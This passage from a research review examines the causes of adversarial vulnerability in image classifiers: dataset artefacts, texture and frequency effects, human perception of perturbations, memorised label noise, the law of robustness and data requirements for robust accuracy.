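*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes adversarial examples that may carry no useful pattern. The attack adds textures generated by simple formulas, without using the network's gradients or the labels. With 1,000 random textures to try on each ImageNet picture, it fooled each of five convolutional networks on more than 72% of pictures. The textures might still carry a useful pattern, since stripes and ripples also occur in real photographs. A version of the fixed-target experiment could settle whether they do. Researchers would add to each picture a texture that networks mistake for the next class, label the picture with that class, and test whether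 a new network trained on the result recognises ordinary images.

The opposite case is a predictive pattern that only one network has learned. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained networks to have different weaknesses. They altered images so that one network's internal response to them resembled its response to unrelated images, then trained the other networks to give the altered images their original labels. With three networks, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. Together the three were 91.3% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 93.9% for a standard ensemble and 77.2% for an adversarially trained one.

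These networks probably still relied on non-robust features, but on different ones, since 91.3% would be hard to reach without any. Yang and colleagues did not retrain a network on the attacked images, which would have tested this more directly. Still, if Crawford and colleagues' measure used such networks as its ensemble, it would probably count many useful features as bugs. Crawford and colleagues did not train their networks to differ, so the problem is probably smaller in their own experiments. They acknowledge that their assumption can fail when training runs differ a lot, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

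Whether an attack transfers also depends on how transfer is defined. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) altered each CIFAR-10 image so that two networks would misclassify it as two different, randomly chosen classes. This worked for over 90% of images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, labelled with either the first network's target classes or the second's. When the two attacked networks were ResNet-18s that had started from the same parameters, a new ResNet-18 reached 50.1% accuracy on ordinary images with one set of labels and 59.2% with the other. Robust features may have leaked into these training sets, because the targets were random. But the result suggests that one image can contain useful evidence for two wrong classes, which two very similar networks weigh differently. Nakkiran would miss such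 cases, because he counted an attack as transferring only if the new network gave the target class. Crawford and colleagues' distance would catch many of them because it registers any shift in the ensemble's output.

Retraining tests the definition of a bug more directly than transfer does, because it shows whether a network can learn anything about ordinary images from the altered ones. But it applies to whole datasets, not single examples, and its result can depend on which network is trained. Waseda and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 at the same time. When the images were labelled with the VGG-16's target classes, a new VGG-16 trained on them classified 71.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, but a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2%, about the same as guessing. With the ResNet-18's target classes as labels, both designs scored above 50%. A failed training run might explain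 the 10.2%. If it doesn't, the patterns that were useful features for the VGG-16 were useless to the ResNet-18.

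## Dataset artefacts as a third possibility

A pattern can predict the labels of new photographs and still be a bad basis for classifying them. Suppose most of the horse pictures in a dataset came from one website, which stamped its address in the corner. The address would help a network identify horses in the test set, although it has nothing to do with the animals. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objected that researchers had argued only about whether the patterns behind adversarial examples are signal or noise, and suggested that some of them may be artefacts, which are neither.

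### Neither signal nor noise

An artefact in Buckner's sense is a regular pattern that arises when an instrument or a method of processing interacts with the world. The appearance of a lens flare in a photograph, for example, depends as much on the lens as on the light. The flare is not noise, because it indicates the position and brightness of the light source, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen it.

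The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Wherever the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number of them removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height there, so it could help someone time heartbeats but would mislead someone measuring their voltage.

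The Doppler effect works similarly. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. Listeners who don't know the cause will wrongly conclude that the horn changed, while those who do can use the shift in pitch to estimate the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to track storms.

Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to how the step size of one operation in the network interacted with the data, then found ways to reduce them. Buckner thinks that non-robust features may have a similar origin in the network's own processing. He also considers it possible that they are real patterns that people cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly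 dark to us.

A dataset artefact, by contrast, exists before anyone trains a network. It is a pattern that predicts the label because of how people recorded, selected or labelled the data, rather than because of what the label means. If one hospital treats the sickest patients and has its own type of scanner, traces of that scanner will predict disease. If photographers mostly take pictures of ships at sea, water will predict "ship". If the people labelling pictures call every small dog on a cushion a chihuahua, cushions will predict "chihuahua". Annotators also leave such patterns in text.

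*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of MNIST in which other researchers deliberately planted an artefact, a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. Networks trained on it did poorly once the pixel was removed. They had used the artefact to learn a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the conditions of data collection change.

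### Grue, and how to test for an artefact

Buckner compares non-robust features to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours after $t$. Goodman argued that "grue" seems an artificial combination only because we start from "green" and "blue", and that "green" would seem artificial if we started from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen". He concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is established in our practice.

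Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, answered that evolution had shaped our sense of which properties are natural, since tracking the right ones helped our ancestors survive. Because networks have no such history, Buckner suggests that they may find predictive properties that people would never have considered, and that some sciences might do well to use them. His main example is protein folding. Using these properties is risky, however, because some may be artefacts.

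The comparison fits shortcuts particularly well. "It is a horse" and "it carries the website's address" give the same answers throughout the benchmark, so no test set from the same source can show which rule a network has learned. Goodman's observers can't examine emeralds from after $t$, but researchers can distinguish the two rules by testing the network on new horse photographs without the address.

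One of the two tests Buckner proposes is triangulation, which means training many different networks on the same data. A feature that they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. This is a sensible test for processing artefacts, but it fails for dataset artefacts, because every competent network will find the website's address. The transfer of adversarial examples between architectures is therefore evidence against processing artefacts but not against dataset artefacts.

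Researchers have to vary the data to detect a dataset artefact. The results of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10.1 rule out quirks of the original test images as the explanation, but not artefacts common to both collections, because the makers of CIFAR-10.1 deliberately followed the original procedure and drew on the same source of images. A stronger test would use new photographs taken with other cameras and labelled by other people.

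The other test is to intervene and see what changes. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but medicine that stopped it would not have changed the trees. With images, the most practical intervention is to change the recording by photographing the same object with a different camera or against a different background. If a pattern changes while the object stays the same, the pattern belongs to the recording.

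Whether a feature is an artefact depends on the purpose, so nobody can count the artefacts in a dataset before deciding where the classifier will be used. Buckner mentions the 2009 *Star Trek* film, in which a fan counted 721 lens flares, all of them there because the director wanted them. Similarly, the water around a ship is an artefact if the classifier must also recognise ships in dry dock, but it is legitimate evidence if the classifier will only ever be used on the open sea.

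### Origin and fragility are separate questions

Artefacts are defined by their origin and non-robust features by their sensitivity to small changes, though writers on adversarial examples often treat them as the same thing. A pattern can be both, neither, or only one of the two. The table gives an example of each of the four cases for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Why the pattern predicts the label | Too strong for the attacker to reverse | Weak enough for the attacker to reverse |
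|---|---|---|
| What the label means | The outline of a horse | The fine texture of a cat's fur |
| How people made the dataset | A bold watermark on most pictures of horses | Faint compression traces, if most pictures of cats came from one website |

The letters of a watermark may differ from their background by 200 of the 255 steps, so an attacker who can change each value by 8 steps cannot erase them. Adversarial training therefore doesn't discourage a network from relying on the watermark, and a network that did so could have excellent robust accuracy. Fur texture, by contrast, is a real part of a cat's appearance, but neighbouring hairs may differ by only a few steps, in which case the same attacker could erase the texture.

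Whether a pattern is fragile also depends on the attack. If the telltale pixel in the altered MNIST is white on black, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 cannot remove it. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, the attacker can erase it and turn another pixel white, because that change has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

Better data collection would remove watermarks and compression traces but not fur. Cleaner data would therefore make networks much harder to attack if their fragile features were mostly dataset artefacts, but would hardly help if those features were mostly like fur.

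### The same pictures with different contrast

Brightness and contrast depend on the camera, the light and later editing more than on what a picture shows. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed such properties and measured the effect on robustness. For each altered version of CIFAR-10, they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way. Their main alteration, saturation, pushes each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 towards black or white:

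$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12 .$$

At $p=2$ nothing changes. At $p=16$, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. The picture looks garish, but a person can still see what it shows.

| Saturation level $p$ | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
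| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (only black and white values) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between $p=2$ and $p=16$, robust accuracy rose by 36 points, while clean accuracy under standard training fell by only 2 points. On MNIST, by contrast, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% to as low as 83.1% when Ding and colleagues softened the edges of the digits, though clean accuracy under standard training stayed at about 99%. They also compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with a version that showed only the edges of each garment. Standard training was less accurate on the edge pictures (88.3% compared with 92.7%), but adversarial training gave much higher robust accuracy on them (86.6% compared with 65.3%).

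Part of the explanation is probably that pixel values can move further apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. Two values of 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart in the original picture and 0.82 apart at $p=16$. But Ding and colleagues found that distance could not explain everything. When they rescaled versions of MNIST until the average distance between classes was equal, robust accuracy still ranged from 89.6% to 98.5%. They also considered that a value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but allowing attacks to go beyond the valid range made almost no difference.

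These experiments show that robustness depends on more than the recognition task, since the objects and labels stayed the same, but they don't show that networks rely on dataset artefacts. The contrast changes applied equally to every class, so contrast could not have predicted the label and could only have made other patterns easier or harder to reverse.

### Texture and fine detail

Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that training them to rely more on shape makes them more accurate and more robust. Yin and colleagues add that networks can reach high accuracy by using texture, but that weather or digital processing easily distorts it. Texture is not necessarily an artefact, since it can be a real feature of the object, like a leopard's spots. The texture of the grass behind the leopard is an artefact because it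 is in the image only as a result of where people photograph leopards.

Another approach is to divide an image by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. The low frequencies make up its broad patches of light and colour, and the high frequencies make up fine detail, such as hairs and sharp edges. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures that kept only the highest frequencies. These pictures were nearly invisible to people, but a network could classify more than 50% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. When the pictures kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

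Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that networks use high-frequency detail that people can't see, and that attackers can therefore fool them by changing it. They give eight striking but selected examples from CIFAR-10. In each, a network classified the picture correctly from its high frequencies alone but misclassified the low-frequency version, which looks almost like the original to a person.

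Another of their results seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, but the difference may come from the test images. Networks trained on only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 scored between 9% and 20% on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10%. Networks trained on only the low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%. Ordinary images are full of broad patches that were missing from the high-frequency training images, and these patches could easily have masked the fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on filtered images, which is a better way to find out whether fine detail predicts the label.

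If attacks worked mainly through high frequencies, making a network less sensitive to those frequencies should protect it. Wang and colleagues tested this by smoothing the filters in a trained network's first layer. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. Smoothing therefore gave only a small part of the protection that adversarial training gives, and left clean accuracy lower.

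One reason may be that the vulnerable frequencies are not always high. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, standard networks were most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency attacks. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole range. The popular idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10.

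Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images that lacked 90% of their lowest frequencies. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The differences between datasets persisted when the researchers used another architecture and when they shrank the larger images, so image size alone does not explain them.

Other work also finds that the dataset matters, but that it is not the only factor. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that heavy blurring reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 18.6%, while a network trained to rely on low frequencies kept 78.3%. On larger images, with a filter that left more detail, a standard network's accuracy fell by only about 7%. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the frequencies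 of adversarial perturbations depend on both the dataset and the model's bias towards certain frequencies.

None of this shows whether the vulnerable patterns are artefacts, because frequency indicates a pattern's scale, not its origin. Fur and compression traces, for example, can have the same frequencies. The differences between datasets could come from how people collected and processed the pictures, or from what the pictures show.

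The frequency experiments show that a network can be robust to some changes and brittle to others. Yin and colleagues cite a case in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. They argue that this happens because adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies, which fog and changes in contrast disturb. But frequency is only a rough guide to which changes a network can withstand. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

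### Fragile features that mislead without an attacker

A feature that is useful only on average must sometimes point to the wrong class. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images. They compared a ResNet-50 that had standard training with one trained adversarially at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.

| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
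|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 66.1% | 10.0% |
| Standard network wrong | 4.3% | 19.6% |

They call the 4.3% "jammed" because they think non-robust features outweighed the evidence for the right answer. The share stayed between 3.1% and 5.3% across 17 adversarially trained networks, including vision transformers. Non-robust features still seem to help more often than they hurt, since the standard network alone was right on more than twice as many pictures.

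Zhang and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the jammed pictures, which raised the standard network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also raised its accuracy. On the pictures that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

In another test, they combined the high frequencies of a jammed picture with the low frequencies of a picture that both networks had classified correctly. The combined picture received the jammed picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They concluded that the misleading detail works only with the picture it came from, an effect they call "spectral-spatial locking".

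Part of the recovery follows from how the pictures were selected. The standard network had misclassified all of them, so any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy. A similar network had classified them all correctly, so many were probably borderline cases in which the right answer was a close second. The pictures in the grafting test, by contrast, were ones that both networks had recognised, and only strong evidence would overturn those answers. A useful control would replace the adversarially trained network with a second standard one. Two standard networks also disagree on some pictures, and if blurring helped just as much there, non-robust features would not be needed to explain the recovery.

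The same doubt applies to what Zhang and colleagues call the "substitution paradox". After they cropped 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures were no longer jammed, but 873 others became jammed. They infer that such transformations redistribute the vulnerability without reducing it. Ordinary borderline cases would behave in much the same way, with some pictures changing in each direction.

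Their comparison of architectures is more informative about dataset artefacts. A watermark should mislead most networks trained on the same pictures. But of the pictures jammed for at least one of two different architectures, typically less than 15% were jammed for both. If each had the same number of jammed pictures, they shared at most about a quarter of them. That is more than chance would produce, so the data play some part. But most of these errors depend on the particular network, which fits Buckner's artefacts of processing, or ordinary mistakes, better than dataset artefacts.

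### Do people perceive anything in the perturbations?

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the person is right about the image and the network is wrong. Buckner questions this because adversarial images are usually artificial, and there may be no fact about what they "really" show. The objection is fair for images generated from scratch, but much weaker for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, because the original photograph was of a real dog.

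Buckner cites Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who altered pictures in ways that fooled both networks and people who had little time to look. In one example, people often mistook an altered picture of a cat for a dog. If human vision responds to the same patterns as the networks, those patterns are less foreign to human perception than they seem.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects and asked which of two labels the network had assigned. People picked the right label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In a further experiment, people guessed how the network had classified altered handwritten digits, and 89% did better than chance.

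Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how agreement was counted. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network's label on just two pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, even blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement. Averaged over all answers, people chose the network's label about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments of this kind matched the network's labels on even half the pictures. For the altered digits, the average was 16%, compared with 11% by chance.

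Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find the source of the remaining agreement. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People could pick "volcano" from a random list because nothing else on it was orange. When the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, they had little basis for choosing. Across ten such patterns, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar ones, where guessing gives 25%. People seem to have noticed colours and curves that fit many objects. The same features led the network to choose one label with more than 99% confidence, even with all thousand labels available.

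This criticism is convincing, but most of these images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they are patterns with no correct label rather than photographs with small changes. The altered digits are closer to this definition, but the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in conspicuous places. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people can perceive the faint changes that PGD makes.

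Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small adversarial changes to images influence human perception, even though a person might dismiss them as harmless imaging artefacts. This suggests that the patterns are not entirely invisible to people. The effect is still much smaller than the complete change of answer that a network gives, so the gap between people and networks remains.

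Even a strong human response to a pattern would not show whether it was an artefact. People can easily read watermarks, which can be artefacts in a dataset, but they cannot see some real features of a bird, such as certain plumage colours that other birds respond to.

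## Memorised label noise and shortage of data

If someone has labelled a picture of a cat "dog", a network can fit that training example only by learning an exception. Unlike a watermark, which helps the network classify new pictures from the same website, the exception doesn't help it classify other cats and dogs. Several researchers have proposed that such exceptions make networks fragile. Others blame a shortage of data, because a robust rule can take far more examples to learn than a merely accurate one.

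### What counts as memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by leaving one example out. Let $A$ be the training method, $S$ the dataset and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same dataset without example $i$. The memorisation score of that example is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Training involves random choices, so each term is the share of training runs in which the network gives the label $y_i$. Suppose the network labels the mislabelled cat "dog" in 98% of runs that include the picture and 3% of runs that don't. The score is then 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5. Memorisation here means memorising labels, not the word-for-word recall of text seen in language models.

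An artefact gives a different result. If a thousand pictures of horses have the same website's watermark, leaving one out changes almost nothing, because the network learns the watermark from the other 999. Each picture's score is therefore close to zero, and the watermark still predicts "horse" in new pictures from that website.

Memorisation resembles learning from artefacts when a network fits an odd example through an incidental mark in it. For example, a photo of a cat mislabelled "dog" may have a scratch across one corner, and the network may learn that the scratch means "dog". Like an artefact, the scratch comes from the recording rather than the animal. But it occurs in only one picture, so it doesn't help predict labels for new data, and the leave-one-out test correctly counts the label as memorised.

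Memorisation can also be useful. Image collections contain many rare kinds of picture, such as a bird from an unusual angle, and some appear only once in the training set. From one example, a learner can't tell a rare but genuine kind of picture from an irrelevant oddity or a mistake. Feldman proved that when rare kinds make up enough of the data, a learner has to memorise such examples, including some with wrong labels, to get close to the best possible accuracy. In one calculation with 50,000 training examples, about 17% were the only examples of their kind, and failing to fit them lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

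Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For about 32% of the training pictures, networks that had seen the picture were more likely to classify it correctly than networks that had not, by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set. They also found 1,298 test pictures whose classification depended heavily on one particular training picture, usually a close lookalike.

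### Black squares, white squares and wrong labels

Nakkiran designed a task in which wrong labels are the only plausible source of fragility. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each value. The network has to identify the colour, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

A simple linear rule solves the task by adding up all the values and checking the sign. Since every value is at least 0.9 away from zero, the rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust because it had learned the right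 boundary but not yet the wrong labels.

Label noise and pixel noise are both necessary. With perfect labels, a network would have no exceptions to learn, and without pixel noise, all the white images would be identical, so no network could label some of them differently.

Fitting a wrong label requires a steep function. A black image and a white one are about 111 apart in straight-line distance, so a network that does not fit the wrong labels can change its score gradually between them. Two images of the same colour are typically only 4.5 apart. If one of them has the wrong label, a network that fits it has to change its score from one class to the other over that shorter distance, which makes the function about 25 times as steep.

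Fitting the wrong labels also lowers the best possible robustness from 0.9 to less than 0.2. Two images of the same colour never differ by more than 0.2 in any value, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can turn any black test image into a black training image labelled "white". A network that fits the training set perfectly will then get it wrong.

But Nakkiran's network failed when each value changed by only 0.01, a twentieth of that limit. In principle, it could have enclosed each mislabelled image in its own small bubble and stayed flat everywhere else. Changing each value by 0.01 would then move an image only 0.55, far too little to bring a typical test image into a bubble 4.5 away. Wrong labels force a network to be steep somewhere, but not beside nearly every test image. The rest of the fragility must come from how the network learned to treat inputs that lie between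 its training examples.

Both sides of the *Distill* debate cited the squares as support. Nakkiran argued that they show adversarial examples can occur in data without non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but noted that standard networks stay robust on the squares as long as there is no label noise or overfitting. They took this as further evidence that vulnerability depends on the data.

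### Wrong labels in real datasets

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several plainly wrong labels in the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with standard training fitted these labels, while adversarially trained networks did not. In benign overfitting, a network fits noisy labels perfectly and still does well on ordinary test data.

To test whether it is also benign under attack, they made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the added noise was weak, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to fit the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. When the noise was strong, the network used each copy's noise pattern to memorise its label, like the scratch on the cat. At the strongest setting, errors under attack rose sharply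 over a range of label noise while errors on ordinary test images stayed near zero. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, at least in the network's internal representation. There were far fewer of them early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

On the full MNIST set, random labels also raised the error rate under attack much faster than the ordinary error rate. In a further test, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the images. A network with standard training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Their conclusion that robust training ignores label noise overstates the result. Fifteen per cent of 60,000 images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those random labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network must have fitted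 most of the wrong labels too.

Sanyal and colleagues offer another reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The training images that adversarially trained networks fail to fit tend to have high memorisation scores, so they include rare but correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones. A network that doesn't learn an unusual cat from the training set will misclassify similar cats in the test set. Both this effect and the loss of non-robust features can lower clean accuracy.

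Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general theorem. Take any region $C$ of the input space that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, chosen at random, and the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

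Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels can be fooled on at least a share $\mu(C)/4$ of inputs by changes of size $\rho$. This is because, with enough examples, most of the well-filled balls contain a mislabelled example, and every other point in such a ball is within distance $\rho$ of that example.

The theorem doesn't cover datasets of realistic size, because $N$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would require some $10^{784}$ training images to explain an effect that already appears on MNIST with 50,000. They also proved that no theorem this general can be much better. For points on a high-dimensional sphere, some classifiers fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust almost everywhere. The strong effect in experiments must therefore depend on which of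 the many possible solutions a network learns.

Paleka and Sanyal also tested the effect of human labelling errors. They used labels from an earlier study in which three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image and about 9% of the majority votes were wrong. They trained networks on these labels, on the original labels, and on labels with the same share of random errors. Random errors made the network more vulnerable to small input changes, but human errors made almost no difference. People tended to mislabel unusual images with high memorisation scores. Such images have few neighbours, so memorising a wrong label for one of them makes few other images vulnerable.

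### The law of robustness

The steepness of a function has a standard measure, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, worked out how large it must be if a model fits noisy labels. For $n$ training examples with $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that

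$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the average variance in the labels that the inputs can't predict, and $\tau$ is how far the model's mean squared error on the training set falls below it.

The main idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Suppose the labels are random, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. In well-spread high-dimensional data, such a function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so the chance that it happens to fit all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

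$$\exp\!\left(p-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right),$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

A model needs about $n$ parameters to memorise the labels, but about $nd$ to memorise them smoothly. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Leaving out constants, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per image, must have a steepness of at least $\sqrt{784}=28$. The minimum falls to about 9 with 600,000 parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

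The law rests on four assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Otherwise a smooth function might fit them all perfectly.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level allows, so it must have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can avoid this.
- The inputs are concentrated in the sense used for spheres earlier, or come from a mixture of such distributions.
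- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them change the function only a little.

Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, so a network would need about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained networks became robust on MNIST between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The law also concerns $\ell_2$ distances and training error, whereas the experiments measured $\ell_\infty$ robustness on test images.

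Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data that need not be concentrated. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed examples with enormous weights that violate the law.

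The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure for classifiers, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles the constant without changing a single decision. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary and proved a similar law for this distance. A classifier that fits noisy labels with about $n$ parameters must have its boundary close to the data on average, and keeping the boundary well away takes about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks did have a larger average distance.

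The law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, but training may produce a much steeper one. For the squares, $nd$ is about 31 million, and a ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. Their ratio is less than 3, so the law requires only slight steepness, yet Nakkiran's network was extremely fragile. Sufficient size may be necessary for fitting noise robustly, but it is not sufficient on its own. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make errors under attack explode even when the true function is robust.

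### When there are too few examples

A shortage of data can cause fragility even when every label is correct. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with bell-shaped distributions in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each input value is much larger, about $d^{1/4}$.

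A single training example is enough to classify new inputs with 99% accuracy. The learner uses the example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. When the classifier adds up $d$ products, the contributions of $\theta$ sum to about $d$ and most of the noise cancels.

The noise does not cancel under attack, because an attacker can shift a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the summed sizes of the weights. Since the weights are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, the shift is about $\varepsilon d\cdot d^{1/4}$, which exceeds the typical score of $d$ unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The classifier becomes robust once $\varepsilon d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ is small, that is, once

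$$n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

One example is always enough for ordinary accuracy, but for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number needed for robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor.

Their proof uses a single perturbation for each class, which works against any classifier the learner produces. Adversarial examples caused by a shortage of data can therefore transfer between models, and this transfer is hard to explain by memorised label noise.

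How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either −1 or +1, and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two is robust after training on a single example. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, an adversarially trained network scored only 47% on attacked test images, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

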